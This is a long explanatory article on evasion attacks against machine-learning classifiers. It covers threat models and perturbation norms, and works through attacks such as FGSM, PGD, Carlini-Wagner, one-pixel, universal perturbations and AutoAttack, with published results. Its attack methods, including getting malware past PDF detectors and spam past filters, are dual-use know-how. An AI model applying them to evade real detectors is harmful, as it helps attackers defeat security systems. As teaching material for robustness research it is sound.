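# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers: how altered inputs cause wrong predictions

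## What is an evasion attack, and how is one described?

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives the wrong answer. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a road-sign classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45".

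The attackers in that experiment changed only what was in front of the camera, not the classifier. Spammers, malware authors and fraudsters can do something similar when a model classifies material they supply. The study of attacks on models that learn from data is called adversarial machine learning, and for years its terms varied between research groups. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current attempt to standardize them.

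### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input, called the input vector x. For a greyscale image, these numbers are the pixel brightnesses, so a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit gives a vector of 784 values. For a PDF file, they may be counts of each keyword in the file. The model uses x to compute a score for each class, and its prediction f(x) is the class with the highest score.

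With two classes, a single score g(x) is enough. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues classify an input as "legitimate" if g(x) is negative and "malicious" otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where g(x) is zero. With more than two classes, the boundary is where the two highest scores tie.

Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the loss small. A loss function computes the loss from the model's scores and the correct label, and the loss is large when the correct label gets a low score. Training usually uses the gradient, a list of slopes for how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes.

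An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. This gives one slope for each pixel or keyword count, and together the slopes show which small changes to the input raise the loss fastest. In a linear classifier, where g(x) is a weighted sum w·x plus a constant, the gradient of g is the list of weights w at every input. In a neural network, which passes the input through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, the gradient varies with the input, but a computer can still calculate it.

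### Adversarial examples and the true label

Let x be an input with true label y, and suppose the classifier gets it right, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with δ in an allowed set Δ.

The difference δ is called the perturbation. The set Δ usually contains every perturbation whose size, by some stated measure, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) call this the most common definition in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* and trace it to work on images.

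In the formula, the altered input keeps the original's label. This is valid only if the true class has not changed, since otherwise the classifier's new answer may be correct. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application on which someone changes "employed" to "unemployed". This is the smallest possible perturbation by number of fields changed, but the applicant is now a worse risk and a refusal would be right.

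For images, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, defended the assumption by arguing that an imperceptibly small change does not normally turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. This is less certain when larger changes are allowed. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it "7", limiting the total change in grey level to about 2.5% of the image's full range. One version of their attack produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7. A second version, under the same limit, added a term that pulled the image towards real 7s, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. It isn't obvious what the right label for that image is, so limiting the size of a change doesn't always ensure that the true class stays the same.

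NIST's glossary defines "adversarial example" more broadly than the early papers did. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term for imperceptible perturbations, whereas the glossary, by Vassilev and colleagues, applies it to any "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" once the model is in use. Stickers that anyone can see therefore qualify, which matches how people now use the term. But the entry doesn't mention the true label. Read literally, it would cover a stop sign that somebody had replaced with a genuine speed-limit sign, so the definition still needs the condition on the true class.

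### Evasion and poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, by inserting or changing training examples or by tampering with the model's parameters, so the trained model is faulty. In an evasion attack, the adversary acts after training and controls only the input. They call both attacks integrity violations, meaning that the model produces predictions that suit the adversary.

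Backdoor poisoning has features of both poisoning and evasion. The adversary corrupts the training data so that the model responds to a particular pattern, such as a small white square, and later adds that pattern to an input. This requires control of both the training data and the test inputs, while evasion requires control of only the test inputs.

The taxonomy places evasion under predictive AI, which here means models that output a class or a number. Its chapter on generative AI covers prompting attacks on systems such as chatbots.

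### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker, and whether an attack is feasible depends on those assumptions. Biggio and colleagues divided their threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and the NIST taxonomy uses the same headings.

An attack's goal can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks a wrong label y* beforehand and needs f(x + δ) = y*. Every successful targeted attack therefore also meets the untargeted goal, but not vice versa. The attack that made a classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" was targeted. With two classes, the distinction disappears because each input has only one wrong label. A malware author wants only one of the two possible errors, which is for malware to be classified as benign.

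Researchers also differ on how far past the decision boundary an altered input should go. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that yields a chosen label, which puts the input just across that boundary. Biggio and colleagues thought this was too fragile for a real attacker, because a defender could catch such inputs by shifting the threshold slightly. Their adversary instead uses the budget to push g as low as possible. The first formulation measures the distance to the nearest error, and the second is probably a better model of an attacker who has one chance to get a malicious file through.

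**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. The exact boundaries vary. Biggio and colleagues granted "perfect knowledge" to an adversary who knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. NIST's general definition of a white-box attack adds the training data, so an attacker who has the parameters but not the data counts as grey-box. In their chapter on evasion, however, Vassilev and colleagues require only the architecture and the parameters. This narrower definition is more useful here because the gradient with respect to the input depends only on those two things.

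The "limited knowledge" adversary of Biggio and colleagues is grey-box by NIST's standard, because she knows the features and the type of classifier but has to gather her own data from a similar source. She uses that data to train a surrogate model, which stands in for the target. Black-box attackers can also use surrogates (a transfer attack), or they can repeatedly send test inputs to the target and use its answers to guide the attack (a query attack).

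**Permitted changes.** Attacks on digital images usually have to keep the perturbation within a size limit and every pixel within its valid range. An attacker who puts stickers on a sign is instead limited in where the changes can go. Eykholt and colleagues used a mask, a grid of zeros and ones, to confine the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign. Inside those parts, the change may be large and plainly visible.

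Other inputs limit how the features themselves can change. It is easy to add an object to a PDF but hard to delete one without corrupting the file, so Biggio and colleagues let their attacker raise keyword counts but never lower them. The altered file also had to keep a working exploit. In financial records, some fields depend on others. If total debt is the sum of mortgage and card debt, an attacker who changes one figure has to change another to match.

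### Measuring the size of a change

A norm condenses a whole perturbation into one number, and different norms can rank the same perturbations differently. Take an image of four pixels with brightnesses between 0 and 1, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and a linear classifier with the score

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 3x₄ − 0.3.

The classifier outputs class A when g is positive and class B when g is negative. Here g = 0.2, so the output is A. Either of the following perturbations changes it to B.

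| Perturbation δ | L∞ (largest single change) | L2 (straight-line length) | L0 (number of values changed) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, +0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4 | −0.15 |
| (0, 0, 0, +0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and by that measure the two are equal. An L∞ budget of 0.05 allows only the first, which spreads a faint change over the whole image. An L0 budget of 1 allows only the second, which leaves three pixels untouched and alters the fourth twice as much. A value of ε therefore means nothing until one names the norm, and also the scale: many papers count brightness from 0 to 255, where 0.05 becomes roughly 13. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double it, but the name has stuck.)

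Biggio and colleagues used another measure, the sum of the absolute changes, or L1 norm. For keyword counts, this sum equals the number of keywords the attacker adds.

### Measuring success

Papers on evasion attacks often report two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attempted adversarial examples that cause a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when attacked within the budget. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, robust accuracy equals 1 minus the attack success rate when the attacker starts only from inputs that the model originally got right. This holds only if both figures are calculated over the same set of inputs.

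Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack on those 90 succeeds 63 times. The attack success rate is 63/90, or 70%. The model still classifies the other 27 correctly, so its robust accuracy on the 90 images is 30%, or 1 minus the success rate. Over all 100 test images, its robust accuracy is 27%, because the 10 images it misclassified before the attack also count as errors. In general, robust accuracy over the full test set is the ordinary accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the success rate, here 0.9 × 0.3.

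The relation also fails for targeted attacks. If 40 of the 63 errors carry the label the attacker wanted, the targeted success rate is 40/90, or 44%, while robust accuracy among the 90 images remains 30%. The other 23 errors lower robust accuracy but don't count as successes for the attacker.

Security researchers often also need to control how many harmless files a malware detector flags, because a detector that flags every file misses no attacks but is useless. Biggio and colleagues fixed the share of harmless files flagged by mistake at 0.5% and reported how many malicious files got through as the attacker's budget grew. Measured robust accuracy is also an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy at that budget, since failing to find a successful δ doesn't prove that none exists.

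### From spam filters to neural networks

Spam filters were an early target. At a conference at MIT in early 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the mail filter POPFile, presented a way to beat them. According to a BBC account quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped find the most effective words. Today this would count as a query attack. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, quoted an objection from Skip Montanaro, who thought the 10,000 messages were unnecessary because an attacker could take the words from the recipient's web pages and mailing-list posts.

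Academic work began at about the same time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's first twenty years, credits Dalvi and colleagues (2004) with showing that slight edits could get spam past linear classifiers. Lowd and Meek (2005) then developed "good word" attacks, which exploited access to a filter's outputs.

Biggio and colleagues extended evasion to non-linear models in 2013 by following the gradient of the classifier's score, g. They tested the attack on malicious-PDF detectors. A linear detector almost always failed after the attacker had added 5 to 10 keywords, and an attacker with a surrogate model trained on only 100 files did nearly as well as one with perfect knowledge. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because g was almost flat far from the decision boundary, which stopped the search. Once the researchers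 added a term that pulls the input towards legitimate examples, the attack worked on neural networks too.

In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image network they studied and every sample they tried. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified. Perturbations designed against the model brought accuracy to zero, though their typical size per pixel was about one-sixteenth that of the noise.

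That paper drew so much attention that many people now date the whole field from it, which Tekeste and colleagues call a widespread misconception. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples. That is reasonable for near-identical images and deep networks, but spammers' edits had already been getting past simpler models for about a decade. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks.

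## How can invisible changes to pixels alter a prediction?

A white-box attacker can compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. In a typical photograph, no single pixel matters much, but the attacker can change all of them at once, each in the direction that raises the loss, and the small effects add up.

### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose the attacker has an L∞ budget of ε, so she may change each pixel value by at most ε. She wants the perturbation δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, but close to x a straight-line approximation of the loss is fairly accurate:

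L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the gradient ∇ₓL. The term L(x, y) doesn't depend on δ, and each of the others involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can choose every δᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. For the whole image at once, this gives

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation per image. After adding δ, the attacker clips any pixel values that fall outside the valid range. For a targeted attack, she computes the loss for the label she wants, y*, and changes the pixels to reduce that loss instead: δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y*)).

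The formula doesn't depend on how steep each slope is because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. Changing a pixel with a tiny slope by the full amount still helps a little, and it doesn't reduce how much the other pixels can change. An L2 limit applies to all the pixels together, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient.

### Why random noise of the same size does almost nothing

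In an invented example, a linear classifier sorts 32 × 32 colour images, the size used in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset, into two classes. Each image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The classifier assigns an image to class A if its score is positive and to class B if it is negative. The unaltered image scores +0.5.

Let ε be 8/255, or about 0.0314, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight and raises every one that has a negative weight. Each change moves the score down by 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.0003. There are 3,072 of them, so the total is

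0.0314 × (3,072 × 0.01) = 0.0314 × 30.72 ≈ 0.96.

The score falls from +0.5 to −0.46 and the class flips, assuming no pixel is so close to black or white that clipping reduces its change. A budget of just over 4 brightness steps would have been enough.

Suppose someone changes every pixel value by the same 8/255 but picks the signs by tossing a coin. About half of the changes push the score up and the other half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The shift in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attack's shift of 0.96 is 55 times larger. To flip the class, the noise would have to shift the score by 29 standard deviations, which never happens in practice. The two perturbations have the same size by the L∞, L2 and L0 norms, and differ only in that the attacker's signs match the weights. Matching the signs makes the shift √n times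 larger than the typical shift from random noise for n pixel values, so the attacker's advantage grows with image size.

The same cancellation explains why training on noisy images does little to protect a network against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. When they added +ε or −ε at random to each pixel during training, the error rate was still 86.2%.

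### From the linear example to real networks

A neural network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks come close because designers choose almost linear components to make training easier. If so, an attack derived from a straight-line approximation should work on them. FGSM is exact for a truly linear model, and when used on one trained to distinguish 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The MNIST network's error rate was nearly as high, at 89.4%, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

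A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see, even though people can still read the digits. The demonstration that made the method famous made a much fainter change to a photograph of a panda. The network was GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The value of ε was 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), nobody would notice the perturbation, but the network labelled the picture "gibbon".

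Larger budgets help FGSM less than one might expect. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an ImageNet test in which the error rate stayed around 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps, a sixteenfold range. This is probably because the straight-line approximation holds only near the original image, so many of the signs are wrong farther out.

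### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient, and step again. According to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), Kurakin and colleagues proposed this first, always starting from the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point instead and made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. It works as follows:

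1. Choose a random starting image within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the budget: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, reset the difference to ε.
4. Clip every value to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then restart from a new random point, and keep the best result.

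As a formula, with Π for the projection, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ).

Suppose a pixel was originally 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.02. If the pixel is now 0.52 and its slope is positive, the step raises it to 0.54 and the projection returns it to 0.53. Under an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds the budget.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 brightness steps and moved it by 2 at a time. Seven such moves total 14, which is more than the limit, so the attack can still reverse a value that it first moved in the wrong direction.

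PGD is restarted from different points because the loss has many separate peaks inside the budget, and a search that only climbs will stop at whichever one is nearest. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height. They therefore conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

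PGD does clearly better than FGSM against networks trained to resist attack. On one such CIFAR-10 network, FGSM left 56.1% of test images correctly classified, PGD with 7 steps left 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps left 45.8%. Restarts combined with more steps also helped on an MNIST network, where a single run of 40 steps left 93.2% correct and 20 runs of 100 steps left 89.3%. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

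### The Carlini and Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD take the budget as given and make the loss as large as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t:

minimize the size of δ, subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ being a valid image.

The condition on the label is awkward because the predicted label jumps from one value to another and gives a gradient search nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a smooth penalty. Let Zᵢ be the network's raw score for class i, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The penalty is

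h(x + δ) = max( largest Zᵢ among the other classes − Zₜ, 0 ),

which is zero once no other class outscores t. The attacker then minimizes a single sum:

‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ).

The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the search stays at the original image and the label doesn't change. A c that is too large makes the search overshoot the decision boundary, leaving a bigger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeded.

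Earlier attacks used the ordinary training loss (cross-entropy) where Carlini and Wagner used h. The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image, where the network is confident, and grows enormously toward the boundary, so no single value of c works for the whole search. In their comparison on MNIST with random target labels, the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with h.

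The altered image must also be a valid one. To keep pixel values in range without clipping, the attacker writes each new value as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and searches over wᵢ. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding can undo a perturbation this small. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded the result and, if the attack no longer worked, adjusted pixels one at a time until it did.

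They also built versions for the L∞ and L0 norms. The table gives the share of their L∞ attacks on an ImageNet network that succeeded, with the average size of the successful changes in brackets. For every method they searched for the smallest ε that worked, so a failure means that no ε was enough.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
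| Repeated gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

If the attacker will accept any wrong label, a single step works as well as the other attacks. If the attacker wants a specific label, a single step almost always fails, and most of the improvement comes from repeating it. The more elaborate optimization mainly makes the perturbation smaller. It is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks but still takes no more than a few minutes per image.

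Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could give an image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness step. Their averages of 0.006 and 0.01, or about one and a half and two and a half steps, suggest that this holds for only some images.

### Changing only a few pixels

These L∞ and L2 attacks are dense, meaning they alter most of the image slightly. A sparse attack alters a few pixels, often by a lot. The L0 version of the Carlini and Wagner attack runs the L2 attack, permanently restores the pixel whose change contributes least to its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack no longer succeeds. For random target labels on ImageNet, this left an average of 410 altered pixels out of 89,401, or less than half a percent.

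Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel in each image. Their method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidates, each consisting of a pixel position and a new colour. It repeatedly mixes candidates to make new ones and keeps those that bring the network closer to a wrong answer. This is a black-box attack because it requires only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients. It changed the predicted label of 68.36% of the CIFAR-10 test images they took from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and 16.04% of ImageNet test images. They tested the ImageNet attack on only one network, AlexNet, whose average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.91%.

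The CIFAR-10 figure depends on the test conditions. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) also lists success rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% for three networks on the original CIFAR-10 set, under more restrictive conditions. A single pixel is a much larger share of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image than of an ImageNet photograph, and because the attack can change it to any colour, the altered pixel is often visible. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a compromise that is harder to notice, which changes five pixels by an average of about 19 brightness steps per colour.

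The 3,072-pixel classifier would easily withstand a one-pixel attack. Changing one value across its whole range moves the score by at most 0.01, so an attacker would have to alter more than 50 values to flip the class. A one-pixel attack succeeds only where a network responds very strongly to a single pixel, and FGSM exploits a different weakness. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) warns that a network vulnerable to one kind of attack may resist the other.

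RisingAttacK, which Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu describe in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations …* (2025), minimizes the L2 size of the perturbation and puts no limit on the number of pixels changed, so it isn't a sparse attack in this sense. It sounds like one in North Carolina State University's press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, which describes its goal as "making the fewest changes to an image".

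An attacker can choose a ranked list of up to 30 labels, not just the top one. Zhang and Wu introduced such attacks in 2020. QuadAttacK (2023) first found the required change in the network's internal features and then worked back to the pixels, whereas Paniagua and colleagues search for the change directly in the image. At each step, their method approximates the network's scores as linear functions of the pixels near the current image. This turns the desired ranking into a short list of linear conditions (first score above second, second above third), and the method solves for the smallest change that meets them. In one demonstration, the researchers took a photograph of a redshank, a wading bird, and made networks rank "mask" first, "analog clock" second and "slide rule" third, continuing through 30 labels drawn at random.

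The resulting perturbation is always a weighted mixture of a limited set of image-sized patterns, called singular vectors, each of which can change every pixel. For 20 targets, there are about a hundred of these patterns, far fewer than the image's 150,528 values. Paniagua and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks and report better results than QuadAttacK's on their own score, which combines success rate with perturbation size.

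### One pattern for many images

So far the attacker has had to compute a new perturbation for each image. With the linear classifier, the best perturbation depends only on the weights, so she could use the same pattern to flip every class A image with a score below 0.96. In a neural network the gradient changes from image to image, so there was no obvious reason to expect a shared pattern.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that universal perturbations exist for the leading image networks of the time. A universal perturbation v has size at most ε and, when added to images, changes the network's label for at least a stated share of them. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, describes the algorithm for finding v, which starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. For each image x whose label v does not yet change, the algorithm finds the smallest extra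 change that would push x + v across the decision boundary, adds that change to v, and projects v back to a size of at most ε. After several passes, v changes the network's label for most of the set.

The algorithm finds the extra change with DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundaries as flat, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats until the predicted label changes.

The 2016 paper attributes the result to the shape of the decision boundaries. The nearest parts of the boundary tend to lie in related directions from different images, so a change that moves one image across the boundary will often move another across too. The patterns also carried over from one network to another. An attacker can therefore compute v in advance and, as *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) points out, add it on the fly to images she has never seen.

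### AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defences have many attacks to choose from, and most of these require them to set step sizes and restarts. They can easily pick a combination that works badly and conclude that the model is robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found two common reasons why PGD fails.

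The first is the fixed step size. Auto-PGD instead starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

The second reason is the cross-entropy loss. If someone multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000, its predictions stay the same, but the probability of the correct class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that doesn't change under such rescaling. It divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Across 43 models, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the measured robust accuracy by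 an average of 4 to 5 percentage points, while the new step-size rule lowered it by only 1 to 2.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help.

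An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows why one attack isn't enough, listing the percentage of test images that networks by Atzmon and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Mądry and colleagues still classify correctly.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
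| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

Cross-entropy almost completely fails against the first network, and FAB finds no adversarial examples for the second. Square is the best single attack in the second and third rows. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a network's gradients are useless or misleading.

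The conjecture that PGD is about as strong as any gradient-based attack held up fairly well for Mądry and colleagues' own networks. AutoAttack reduced their reported robust accuracy from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST and from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10. The conjecture does not hold for networks whose gradients vanish. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models from published defences. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8, including one MNIST model that fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

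AutoAttack became the common benchmark mainly because it needs no tuning. Two teams that run it on the same model should get nearly the same figure, and a team cannot make its own defence look stronger by choosing weak settings. Croce and Hein, who created it, called it a minimal test and not the ultimate attack. They had to modify it for classifiers that add randomness to their calculations. They averaged the gradient over 20 runs and dropped the FAB attack, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation moves them back to the correct side.

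## Why do accurate classifiers have these weaknesses?

A standard CIFAR-10 network can classify about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, but none of them under an L∞ attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. Researchers have proposed many explanations and have not settled on one. The leading explanations, more than one of which can be true, are that networks behave too much like linear classifiers, that they rely on patterns which predict the label but are easy to alter, and that they assign far too much of the space of possible images to each class.

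### Local linearity

Szegedy and colleagues first suspected that adversarial examples lie in improbable "pockets" of the input space, according to *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020). Others blamed extreme non-linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are instead so close to linear that thousands of tiny changes to the input add up, as they do in a linear classifier.

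Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's score for each digit. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples sat in small pockets, moving a little further should have brought the right answer back. The direction of the change therefore mattered much more than the exact end point.

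This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often works on another. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so they are vulnerable in similar directions. To test this, the researchers made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly non-linear and confident only near particular points. The researchers concluded that linearity was a major cause of the shared errors but didn't explain all of them.

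A nearly linear network should also be confident about images unlike any in its training data, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, and it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them. The RBF network did so for none, but RBF networks generalize poorly, and the deep versions that resisted attack were hard to train.

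The main problem with this explanation is that networks are not very linear, even close to an input. Many image networks compute a function made of linear pieces, and the strict form of the argument requires the original image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that networks are significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper calls the assumption falsified, which is right for the strict form, but a function can still be roughly linear across many pieces if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes.

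Other evidence against the linearity explanation is stronger. PGD outperforms FGSM because it recomputes the gradient at each step, which wouldn't help if the gradient were constant. Less linear networks are not generally more robust. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* notes that some linear classifiers don't suffer from adversarial examples, so linearity isn't sufficient to cause them.

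Linearity explains how small changes add up once a classifier has weights that let them, but not why training produces such weights. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), by Tanay and Griffin, proposed that the decision boundary tilts until it passes close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the network fits chance patterns in its training set. If so, better training should remove the weakness.

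### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these weaknesses come largely from the data. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label, even in new images, so networks trained only for accuracy tend to use them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

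E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has applied the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ to every input:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

An invented example shows why training favours such features. Suppose a classifier receives two independent, normally distributed measurements, x₁ and x₂. In one class x₁ averages +1 and in the other −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The averages for x₂ are only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The sign of x₁ gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of x₂ 98%. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score x₁ + 40x₂ and an accuracy of 98.7%.

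An attacker who shifts the second measurement by 0.2 moves this score by 8. A typical input scores 5, so accuracy drops to 9%. A classifier that used only the first measurement would start at 84% accuracy and fall to 79% if that measurement were shifted by 0.2. The fragile classifier is the best possible one for unaltered inputs, so its weakness doesn't come from a bug or overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two overlapping clouds of this kind mathematically and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between the natural scale of the data and the norm that limits the attacker.

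Whether real images contain such features is an empirical question, and their best-known experiment addresses it directly:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a new class t and run a targeted attack until the classifier answers t. The image still looks the same to a person.
3. Relabel the image as t. A picture of a cat might now carry the label "deer".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
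5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The researchers chose t at random for each image in one version of the experiment, and in another by a fixed rule that assigns all images of one class to the same new class. The training set in step 4 looks almost entirely mislabelled to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, a network that learned from them should be useless on real images.

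| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

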